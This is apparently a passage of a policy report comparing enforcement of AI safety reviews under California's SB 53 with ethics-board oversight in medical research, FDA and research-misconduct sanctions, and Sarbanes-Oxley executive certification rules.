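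Taking away the profits is a weak deterrent when violations are rarely caught. If Larkfield were caught only one time in ten and had to surrender the whole $100 million each time, it would still come out ahead on average. An injunction could hurt it far more, because a judge who stopped Larkfield from training its next model until its monitors worked could set it back months against its competitors. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for monetary penalties, which may be another reason California turned to its older laws.

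A lawsuit also exposes records. Once a case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a judge can order OpenAI to produce test logs and internal messages and can punish it for refusing. Bonta learned of the 80 incidents before he filed his case. For a company that conducts its reviews almost entirely in private, the prospect of a court reading its records may be a stronger reason to do the tests properly than a $1 million fine. Damage to a developer's reputation is harder to measure, but it could drive away customers, as well as staff who can easily find work at a rival.

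These pressures work only if someone brings a case, and California has financial reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence that the state will act against a company it profits from.

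Heavier penalties could discourage developers from disclosing incidents. Bonta's complaint draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less. A legislature could limit this effect by reserving the largest fines for concealment and false statements, and setting much lower fines for breaches that a company promptly reports itself. SB 53 lets a court adjust the penalty to the severity of the violation, but it does not guarantee a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation.

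## What makes an ethics committee's decision binding in medical research?

The US government can punish a bad review in medical research far more heavily than California can punish one at an AI developer. Federal regulators can halt nearly all of a university's federally funded research on people if its ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in US law, doesn't do its job. They did this at Duke in 1999 and at Johns Hopkins in 2001.

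Two similar sets of federal rules govern these boards. The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Review Boards*, cover trials of drugs, medical devices and other products the agency regulates.

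### From protocol to approval

Suppose a lung specialist at Westmere, a fictional university hospital, wants to give healthy volunteers an experimental drug. She writes a protocol describing what she will do to the volunteers, what could go wrong and how she will get their consent, and submits it to Westmere's board.

The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are outside science, and someone who has no connection to Westmere and no close relative there. One person can fill two of these roles. A member with a conflicting interest in the study, such as a co-investigator, may answer questions about it but can't otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, but they don't vote.

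Unless the study poses minimal risk, a majority of the committee's members must meet to discuss it, and a majority of those present must vote for it. They have to find that the researcher has minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that she will choose volunteers fairly and obtain their informed consent. Under the rules, members should disregard the long-range effects on society of applying the study's findings, because their job is to protect the volunteers.

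The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minimal-risk study alone, but only the full board can refuse one.

The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, although under the Common Rule these reviews usually stop when only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. If the specialist wants to double the dose in the third month, she needs the board's approval first. She can change the study without approval only to remove an immediate hazard. The board can send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend a study that breaks its conditions or unexpectedly causes serious harm. It must report a suspension to Westmere's officials and to the government.

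### The one-way override

Westmere's president can block a study that the board has approved. But under section 46.112 of the Common Rule, officials "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The FDA's rules contain the same sentence.

The rule lets Westmere's president block a study but not force one through, because the two possible mistakes harm different people. If the president wrongly blocks a study, Westmere loses a grant and medicine may lose a discovery. If the president could wrongly force one through, a volunteer might die for a grant that benefits the hospital. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the reverse, and Westmere, unlike OpenAI, can't remove the rule.

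The president still has some influence. The federal rules require Westmere to give the board enough staff but don't specify who appoints its members or who can remove them, so the president may be able to replace a stubborn chair. The rules also require approval by "an IRB" rather than a particular one, which leaves room to try a second board.

### Money, data and publication

Before a federal agency pays for research on people at Westmere, the hospital must promise in writing, in what is called an assurance, to follow the Common Rule. Westmere must also certify that a board has approved each study the agency supports, and a study can't begin until the agency has received its certification.

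The government can restrict or suspend an assurance. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), a suspension effectively stops all of an institution's research that needs a board's review. A careless review of one lung study could therefore interrupt a colleague's cancer trial. This risk gives every researcher at Westmere a reason to want a competent board, though the interruption may seem unfair to the colleague.

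A drug company that pays for its own trials has no federal grant to lose, so the FDA relies on the company's need to sell the drug. The company can't start a trial that requires advance submission to the FDA until a board has approved it. If a trial goes ahead without a board's review, the FDA may refuse to consider the data in support of the drug, and the company could lose years of work. The company must still submit the data if another rule requires it, so it can't use the lack of review to hide bad results. The FDA can also make a board stop approving new studies, or disqualify it.

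Medical journals add a weaker sanction. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code, a committee must approve research before it begins, and journals should not accept reports of research that violates the code's principles. The risk of rejection can influence researchers who need neither a grant nor the FDA's permission, but only if they want to publish.

### Duke, 1999

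In December 1998 the Office for Protection from Research Risks, which then enforced the Common Rule, made a random visit to Duke University Medical Center. The Cancer Letter, which obtained the office's letters, reported in *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) that the office listed 22 deficiencies or concerns. The office thought Duke's only ethics board might have too much research to oversee. The board kept poor records, and two of its alternate voting members ran Duke's grants and contracts office, which gave them an apparent conflict of interest.

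Duke reported on 1 February that it had removed the two officials. The regulators later found that both had served as voting members at three meetings that winter, including one on the day of the report. The board didn't have a quorum without them, so any decisions it made at those meetings were invalid. Duke expected to need until July or August to recruit and train members for a second board.

On 10 May 1999 the office suspended enrolment in about 2,000 studies at Duke. People already enrolled could continue only if it was in their interests. One cardiologist had to send a patient with chest pains home on the first day of therapy, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999). A 12-member Duke task force produced an acceptable plan, and the office lifted the suspension after four days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke*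 reported that another 274 studies stayed on hold until a board could re-evaluate them. Duke had to create a second board by 1 June, improve its training and send the government quarterly reports.

A drug industry spokesman said the office could have settled the matter without the chaos of a suspension. The office's director, Gary Ellis, blamed Duke's "enduring unresponsiveness". The timing supports Ellis, because five months of letters had failed to get a plan from Duke, and the suspension got one in four days. But Duke said the problems were administrative and that no patients had been harmed. The case is therefore good evidence that a suspension can make an institution change its procedures, but weaker evidence that it makes patients safer.

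Stanford reviewed its record-keeping in response to the research ban at Duke, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around US* (1999). The Institute of Medicine counted seven more research centres where regulators halted some or all studies within a year.

### Johns Hopkins, 2001

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. She inhaled hexamethonium, a lung irritant that the FDA had not approved, and died about a month later, on 2 June 2001, as Bren (2001) reported in the FDA's magazine.

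The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), which had replaced the office that suspended Duke, sent investigators to Hopkins in July. They found that a routine database search would have turned up published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, but neither the researchers nor the board had obtained it. The board also didn't know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only. The first volunteer to inhale it coughed and was short of breath for eight days. The researchers gave it to more people before those symptoms cleared up and before telling the board about them.

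The board at Hopkins had approved the study that killed Roche, so nobody had to override the board to start it. The board had not discussed the study at a full meeting. This was normal at Hopkins, where a subcommittee looked at protocols first and the full boards never individually discussed most of them. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

On 19 July the office suspended Hopkins's assurance. The order affected 2,400 studies involving 15,000 people and put $300 million of federal funding at risk, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. That sum is 300 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Hopkins also agreed to pause privately funded studies that the FDA regulated.

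California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that Hopkins called the order unwarranted. Hopkins argued that its screening process identified every relevant issue before a full meeting. The Office for Human Research Protections replied that its visitors had unanimously found that the subcommittee was pre-empting the full board's review. The office reinstated the assurance on 22 July, after three days, but most of the riskier studies had to wait until a full board had properly reviewed them.

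The government had stopped so much research at once that the boards then faced a large backlog and strong pressure to hurry, which they were supposed to resist. On 24 July one of them approved a study after its lead investigator pointed out that "you don't have the whole protocol", according to an October letter from the Office for Human Research Protections. A member thought the consent form was inaccurate but said it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it". The day before, a board had approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present.

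The year of supervision that followed probably did more good than the three-day shutdown. Hopkins sent the government regular progress reports, trained its researchers, hired more staff and increased the number of boards at its medical school from two to four. The Office for Human Research Protections (2002) visited again in June 2002 and removed the remaining restrictions that August.

### Who chooses and pays the board

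A hospital can set up its own review board and fill all but one of the seats with its employees. Those employees may be reluctant to refuse a study that would bring in money or prestige, and they often review studies on top of their main jobs. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department concluded that the boards' effectiveness was "in jeopardy" because they had too much work and too few resources. A follow-up in 2000 found that many institutions still gave continuing review a low priority and that boards knew little about what happened during trials, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress IRB System Reform*.

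Employees who sit on a hospital's ethics board know its researchers and patients, and they aren't always lenient. The Cancer Letter reported that one investigator at Duke described its board as "nitpicky". But Duke's board could be strict about a new protocol and still fail to check on the study a year later.

A hospital or drug company can also pay a commercial board to review a study. A commercial board that refuses too many studies may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, much as honest pollution auditors in Gujarat risked losing theirs. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell a board about any earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping for a favourable board was not a big enough problem to justify a rule. This conclusion is only mildly reassuring, because without such a rule a board may never learn that another board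 has refused the study.

A good argument for commercial boards is that they don't belong to the university that wants the grant. They can also employ full-time staff. When federal regulators allowed Virginia Commonwealth University to resume research after a suspension in 2000, the university handed its reviews to the commercial Western Institutional Review Board, according to VCU News' *OPRR approves VCU’s revised MPA*. The government thus accepted a paid outside board as a remedy for a failing internal one. A commercial board has a different conflict of interest from a hospital's own board, and it isn't obvious which conflict is worse.

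### Delay and disagreement

Boards can take months to decide, and they don't always reach the same answer. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through 35 boards. The boards at the two lead sites took 57 and 122 days to give a final response. Of the 19 boards that received the first protocol, 11 requested no changes and seven wanted changes to the consent documents. Half of the 16 boards that received the second protocol wanted changes to its consent documents. About a third of the requested changes to consent documents concerned readability, grammar or usage.

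Volunteers benefit from a form they can understand, but they gain little when several hospitals each edit the same form differently. Boards sometimes agree. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals obtained approval for the same protocol without revisions, 13 of them after independent review. Some disagreement is unavoidable because no formula determines whether a risk to a volunteer is reasonable.

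Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies that run at more than one US site to use a single ethics board. This saves time, but if that board misses a danger, no second board is likely to catch it. Hospitals also don't always trust the arrangement. According to *Consent Builder*, sites sometimes repeat the full review because they are unsure how to apply a similar policy from the National Institutes of Health.

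### Research that no board has to see

Federal law usually doesn't require a company to get an ethics board's approval for an experiment it pays for itself, unless it is testing a product the FDA regulates. In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week to find out whether seeing more positive or negative posts would affect what they posted. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its board didn't need to review it because Facebook had collected the data.

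The journal *PNAS* published the results in 2014. After a public outcry, it added a note expressing concern that the users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. In the note, the journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The journal could have refused to publish the paper, but by then the experiment had been over for two years.

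Lawmakers could exempt trivial product tests from review without exempting every private experiment, as the Common Rule already does for some low-risk research. This would address one defence of the gap, which is that companies constantly test small changes, such as button colours, and reviewing them would take up most of a board's time. States can also go further than federal law. In 2002 Maryland, where Roche died, extended the federal protections to all research on people in the state, regardless of who pays for it.

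## How are false or missing records caught and punished in medical research?

An ethics board works mostly from documents that the researcher supplies, so false documents can hide a danger from it. Between January 2008 and March 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested several boards by sending them a fake study. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

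### A fake implant and three real boards

The investigators invented a company and an implant that would supposedly help women heal after surgery. They forged a medical licence and a CV for a fictitious researcher, and falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. They then sent the protocol to three commercial boards, chosen because they asked for less paperwork than others.

One of them, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast hadn't asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol or searched the FDA's public database, which had no record of the device. Another board asked for the animal results, and the third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. The investigators withdrew both applications because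 they couldn't invent convincing answers. A member of one of these boards later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Three boards are too few to show how often this happens, and the way the investigators chose them may have favoured careless ones. But the test shows that the choice of board can decide the outcome. A dishonest company could have applied to all three and used only Coast's approval. None of the boards questioned the forged licence or CV, so the two careful boards caught a bad study without noticing that it was a fraud. They might have approved a fraudulent study that copied a competent protocol.

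The investigators also registered a fake ethics board with the US health department, using a mailbox as its address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The department also approved an assurance in which the fake device company named the fake board as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and assurances a month without checking whether the information was true. Officials told GAO that more checking wouldn't be worthwhile, because a liar would probably be caught when applying for a grant. But one of the boards that rejected the implant said the assurance number had made the company look credible.

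BioWorld reported that Coast had complained publicly of an apparent congressional sting that used false credentials. The complaint has some merit, because the system relies on applicants to be honest, but it doesn't explain why two other boards asked for evidence and Coast didn't. On 14 April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) says Coast agreed to review no new studies of FDA-regulated products and to let no new volunteers into existing ones. Coast was overseeing about 300 studies at the time, and the FDA had no specific evidence that any of them put volunteers at risk.

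Coast had planned to reform and reopen, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the research-ethics association PRIM&R. Instead, several large customers left and its owners closed the company, according to FDA Law Blog's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. The customers needed approvals that the FDA would respect, and Coast could no longer provide them. But Coast had advertised the speed of its reviews, and its customers left only after the exposure, so they left because Coast was caught rather than because it was lenient.

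### How often anyone inspects a board

In *Institutional Review Boards*, GAO (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year. The Office for Human Research Protections completed about seven, so each year it inspected less than 1% of the boards it oversees.

The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while the Office for Human Research Protections faulted the review board's conduct in 42% of its own. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the office also counts less serious breaches. Its inspections are also more thorough. Teams of eight to ten people read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while FDA inspectors sample no more than three protocols. If a tenth of a board's reviews were faulty, an inspector who read three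 random files would have a 27% chance of seeing a faulty one, and a team that read 40 would have a 99% chance. Some of the FDA's clean results may therefore reflect how few files its inspectors read.

Inspectors rarely punish what they find. Over those 12 years, the FDA restricted eight boards. The Office for Human Research Protections, which had halted most research at Johns Hopkins in 2001, restricted no boards or institutions.

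Neither agency measures whether the boards protect volunteers. Inspectors check that a board keeps minutes, follows written procedures and has enough members present to vote. A board could meet all these requirements and still approve a dangerous drug. GAO suggested several ways to measure effectiveness, including mock protocols, which would work like a regular Coast test. The agencies held public meetings on this in 2023 and 2024, but by December 2025 they had adopted no new measure, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

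Inspections have only partly recovered since the pandemic. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 86 board inspections, up from 29 in 2021, and only two required official action. The FDA calculated that it would need more than 300 routine inspections a year to reach every board once in five years. It also found that independent boards, such as Coast, reviewed about half of FDA-regulated research but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, which is a sensible use of limited staff.

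### Warning letters and disqualification

The FDA inspects individual researchers more often than boards. In fiscal 2024 it classified 609 such inspections and found that 15 required official action. Common faults included departing from the protocol and keeping inadequate or inaccurate patient records. The FDA can overrule its inspectors on how serious a fault is. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that inspectors told GAO they were frustrated when the agency's drugs centre overrode their recommendations.

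For serious violations, the FDA can send a public warning letter that demands corrections and threatens further action. Coast received one before its April 2009 letter. According to *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews*, Coast's board had rejected an advertisement for volunteers as coercive. The chief executive then, in effect, tried to override the board by appointing a new member and telling him to review the advertisement again on his own. The FDA objected that the member lacked the experience for this and that the board's chair hadn't chosen him. Even after this warning, Coast's board carelessly approved the fake implant.

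A more severe penalty is disqualification. Under section 312.70 of its regulations, the FDA can disqualify an investigator who has "repeatedly or deliberately" broken the rules for drug trials or submitted false information. Suppose Westmere's lung specialist records breathing tests that she never performed. The FDA could disqualify her for deliberately inventing a single test. If her records were repeatedly wrong, it could disqualify her without proving that she meant to deceive anyone.

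The specialist could first explain herself and ask for a hearing. If she lost, she could no longer receive experimental drugs or run trials of any product the FDA regulates. The FDA would also re-examine every application that used her data, and it could withdraw a drug's approval if the remaining evidence were too weak. A drug company can therefore lose a product because of a researcher it hired, so it has a reason to check her records itself.

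Disqualification can be slow. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The FDA began proceedings to disqualify James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, but the case ended only in 2005, in a settlement with the Justice Department. The government alleged that the researchers had misrepresented the study's findings to regulators and to the boards overseeing it. Wilson admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to lead FDA-regulated trials on people until 2010, and the university paid about $517,000.

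### Ranbaxy and the Application Integrity Policy

Disqualifying one researcher doesn't help much if a whole company produces unreliable data. Since 1991 the FDA has had an Application Integrity Policy for such cases. If a company has made untrue statements that raise significant doubts about its data, the FDA can stop evaluating its applications. The company must then find out what went wrong, usually with outside auditors, and convince the FDA that its data are reliable.

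The FDA applied the policy in February 2009 to the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib. To learn how long a medicine keeps, a manufacturer stores samples and tests them at fixed intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, but reported false dates that would have looked properly spaced to a regulator.

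The policy reverses the usual burden of proof. The FDA could stop its reviews without showing that each of the factory's results was false, and Ranbaxy had to show that its data were sound. A manager who invented one result would risk holding up every other application from the site. Such delays are expensive for a maker of generic drugs because the first company to reach the market often earns the most.

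But the halt covered only one of Ranbaxy's factories. In November 2011 the FDA approved a generic version of the best-selling cholesterol drug Lipitor that Ranbaxy made in New Jersey. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Dinesh Thakur, the former employee who had exposed the fraud, received about $48.6 million. US prosecutors didn't charge any of the executives.

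### Misconduct findings and prison

The US health department has separate rules for false data in the research it funds. These rules, in part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, excluding honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct requires that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that misconduct is more likely than not.

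The department revised the rules in 2024, and institutions had to apply the new version from January 2026. It defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of false data or plagiarism. It also lets investigators treat missing records as evidence of misconduct if a researcher knowingly destroyed them after learning of an accusation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Without this rule, someone who had invented an experiment could improve their position by deleting the files.

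The researcher's own institution investigates, and the federal Office of Research Integrity reviews the investigation. Westmere's investigators would know where the specialist kept her notebooks, but the hospital might have to repay her grants if they found against her. Federal review reduces this conflict of interest but can't remove it, because the reviewers depend heavily on the evidence Westmere collected.

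A finding of misconduct can lead to debarment, which bars someone from federal research funds, usually for a few years. Dong-Pyou Han, a scientist at Iowa State University, mixed human antibodies into rabbit blood to make an experimental HIV vaccine look effective. In 2013 he agreed to a three-year exclusion. Senator Chuck Grassley objected that this was a light penalty for fraud that had brought in millions of dollars in grants. Prosecutors later charged Han with making false statements, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay $7.2 million.

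Prosecutions like Han's are rare and can't be relied on for most enforcement. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew a statement was false, which is difficult when several people in a laboratory handle the same samples. Han's case was unusually clear because he had confessed.

### The false data that cost Duke $112.5 million

In March 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million over falsified data from a lung research laboratory. According to the Justice Department, Duke had used the data in applications and progress reports for 30 federal grants between 2006 and 2018. The government alleged that a research technician, Erin Potts-Kant, had falsified or fabricated measurements of lung function in mice. Duke began examining her data after catching her using university credit cards for personal purchases.

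The case rested on the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a university can't protect itself by declining to look. It can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties. Duke settled, so no court decided how much its managers had known.

Joseph Thomas, a former Duke research analyst, brought the case on the government's behalf and received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement. Duke paid more than 200 times as much as the University of Pennsylvania had paid after Gelsinger's death, though the mouse data hurt nobody. The Act measures harm in federal dollars, so it protects the government's money much better than it protects volunteers.

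### Who bears the penalty

| Sanction | What triggers it | Who bears it | Effect on honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Serious violations found by the FDA | The researcher, board or company named | Weak unless customers react |
| Disqualification | Repeated or deliberate violations | The researcher, and any product that relied on the data | Makes false data a risk to a career, and gives sponsors a reason to check |
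| Application Integrity Policy | Untrue statements that cast doubt on a company's data | The company's pending products | One lie can delay many honest applications |
| Misconduct finding and debarment | Intentional, knowing or reckless falsification | The researcher | Threatens future funding, but the employer investigates |
| False Claims Act | False claims for federal money, made knowingly or recklessly | Usually the institution | Rewards insiders who report fraud |
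| Prosecution | Knowing false statements to the government | The person or the company | Severe but rare |

Penalties on individuals punish whoever wrote the false record, but may not punish a superior who demanded good results. Penalties on an institution give its leaders a reason to supervise people like Potts-Kant, but also a reason to keep quiet about what they find. The whistleblower's share counters this by making it risky to keep quiet.

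Acting against the product removes the incentive to falsify records. If Ranbaxy's invented tests can't win approval for a drug, the company gains nothing from them, even if nobody identifies the person who changed the dates. But this approach may also make patients wait longer for a medicine that works.

### The trial results that nobody files

These penalties all concern records that someone made or should have kept. A company can also mislead doctors by hiding a failed trial, even if it writes nothing false. Sponsors of many drug and device trials must publish their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, within a year of the trial's primary completion date.

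*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, The Lancet, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of them, including 41% on time.

The law allows heavy fines for failing to submit required information to ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2021, a sponsor could be fined up to $12,316 for the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $12,316 for each further day if it hadn't complied within 30 days of a formal notice, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Issues First-Ever Rebuke to Sponsor for Failing to Submit ClinicalTrials.gov Info*. At that rate, a sponsor that failed to comply for a year after the deadline could owe about $4.5 million for one trial.

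The FDA sent its first formal notice only in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress created the duty. A federal court in New York had ruled that the agency does not have to send a notice until it determines that a sponsor failed to report, and that it may choose whether to make that determination, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Cracks Down on ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Failures* (2021). The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines later petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

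By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). It had not collected any fines, TechTarget reported that month in *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*.

The FDA's few notices seem to have worked. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first, had published its results behind a paywall but added them to the public website only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen, whose trial of a dry-eye drug had failed to meet its main goals, submitted its results within the 30 days allowed. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists a later response letter in six of eight cases and no fine in any. But a sponsor that expects a 30-day warning before any fine has little financial reason to report until the warning arrives,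 and very few sponsors ever receive one.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the website. The equivalent figure in the Lancet study was 36%, which suggests some improvement, although the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial.

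The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most failures to report results come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. When results are missing from the website, readers can't tell from that alone whether the company forgot to post them or hid them. Routine fines would help in both cases, because they would lead disorganised companies to put someone in charge of the deadline and would penalise dishonest companies for withholding results.

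Most sponsors eventually report their trial results without being fined, so habit, professional norms and fear of embarrassment must explain some of the compliance. These motives are probably weakest when a trial has gone badly, which is when doctors most need the results. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

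## How does corporate law hold executives and directors to internal controls?

In medical research, the penalty for a false record usually falls on the person who wrote it or on their institution. US law on listed companies also holds executives responsible, by making them sign for records that other people prepared. Directors have a separate duty, which Delaware judges developed, to make sure that bad news reaches the board. Both requirements now apply to some AI developers.

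### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from its investors. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents that autumn while federal regulators were looking into the company. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress he was not an accountant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 made that a much weaker defense for executives.

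Suppose Larkfield is a listed company. Its finance staff draft each quarterly and annual report, but section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no false statement that would matter to an investor. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, which are routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also send it. If they learn of a fraud by managers, however small, they must tell the auditor and the board's audit committee.

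A chief executive can't check every ledger, so many companies ask managers lower down to sign certifications of their own. This gives a division head a reason to ask awkward questions before the financial report goes out. But the process can also become a formality, with managers signing because their colleagues did.

Section 906 adds a second certification, with criminal penalties. The same two executives must state that the report fairly presents the company's financial condition and results "in all material respects", as the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute* explains. Under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 1350*, executives who certify a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they do so wilfully. Then-senator Joe Biden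 put on record a letter in which the Justice Department agreed that it could also prosecute executives who fail to certify (*Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Biden 2003).

Section 404 would require Larkfield's managers to assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. If the company is large enough, its outside auditor would also have to give a separate opinion. If either finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that a serious error could get past the controls, the company would have to disclose it publicly, even if nobody has shown that an error occurred.

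Section 802 applies far beyond listed companies. Earlier law punished anyone who "corruptly persuades" others to destroy, alter or conceal evidence, according to the Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002), but it was weaker against people who destroyed evidence themselves. Section 802 made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify any record with the intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if the agency hasn't yet opened an investigation. A Larkfield manager who wrote that outside biologists had tested L4, intending to mislead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could be committing a federal crime even though Larkfield's shares aren't listed and the file has nothing to do with money. If the manager only wanted to impress the head of research, section 802 probably wouldn't apply.

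### Who inspects the auditors

Before 2002, American accountants largely oversaw one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires the audit firm, and the Act bars the firm from selling the same client most kinds of consulting.

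The board's inspectors select individual audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The auditor had not done so in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms in the United States, the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures probably exaggerate how bad the average audit is, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. A client's accounts can also be right even if its auditor did too little work. Still, 20% is a high rate for the profession's richest firms after two decades of federal inspections.

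Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. Partners at KPMG obtained the board's confidential list of the audits it planned to inspect, and staff reviewed some of those files again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Costs and benefits

The best evidence on cost comes from Peter Iliev's 2010 study in the *Journal of Finance*, which compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. He found that complying roughly doubled small companies' audit fees in the first year and lowered their market value, though it also made their managers report earnings more cautiously. The cost has since fallen. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's opinion paid a median of 13% more in audit fees.

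In 2017, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay studied small companies that did not need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. They estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some managers reported that their controls worked when they probably didn't, and their companies lost an estimated $719 million in earnings because nobody fixed the problems. The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on a model of which companies had hidden weaknesses. The results do suggest that managers rate their own controls more generously when no outsider will check them.

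John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research in 2014 and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that nobody could say with confidence how much of the improvement was due to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Stock exchange rules, accounting rules and prosecution practices also changed in the same few years.

### Executives in court

Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. He said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count. A judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

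Convictions for a false certification alone are very rare. Prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was wrong, and once they have that evidence they can usually charge the fraud itself, which carries sentences at least as long. Requiring a signature probably does more good before the report is filed, because executives want to know what is in a report they are about to sign. The signature has also helped the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, bring civil cases against executives who certify false reports.

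Recovering executives' pay requires less proof. Under section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer return bonuses and profits from share sales from the 12 months after the faulty accounts were first issued, even if neither took part in the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of any part in the fraud.

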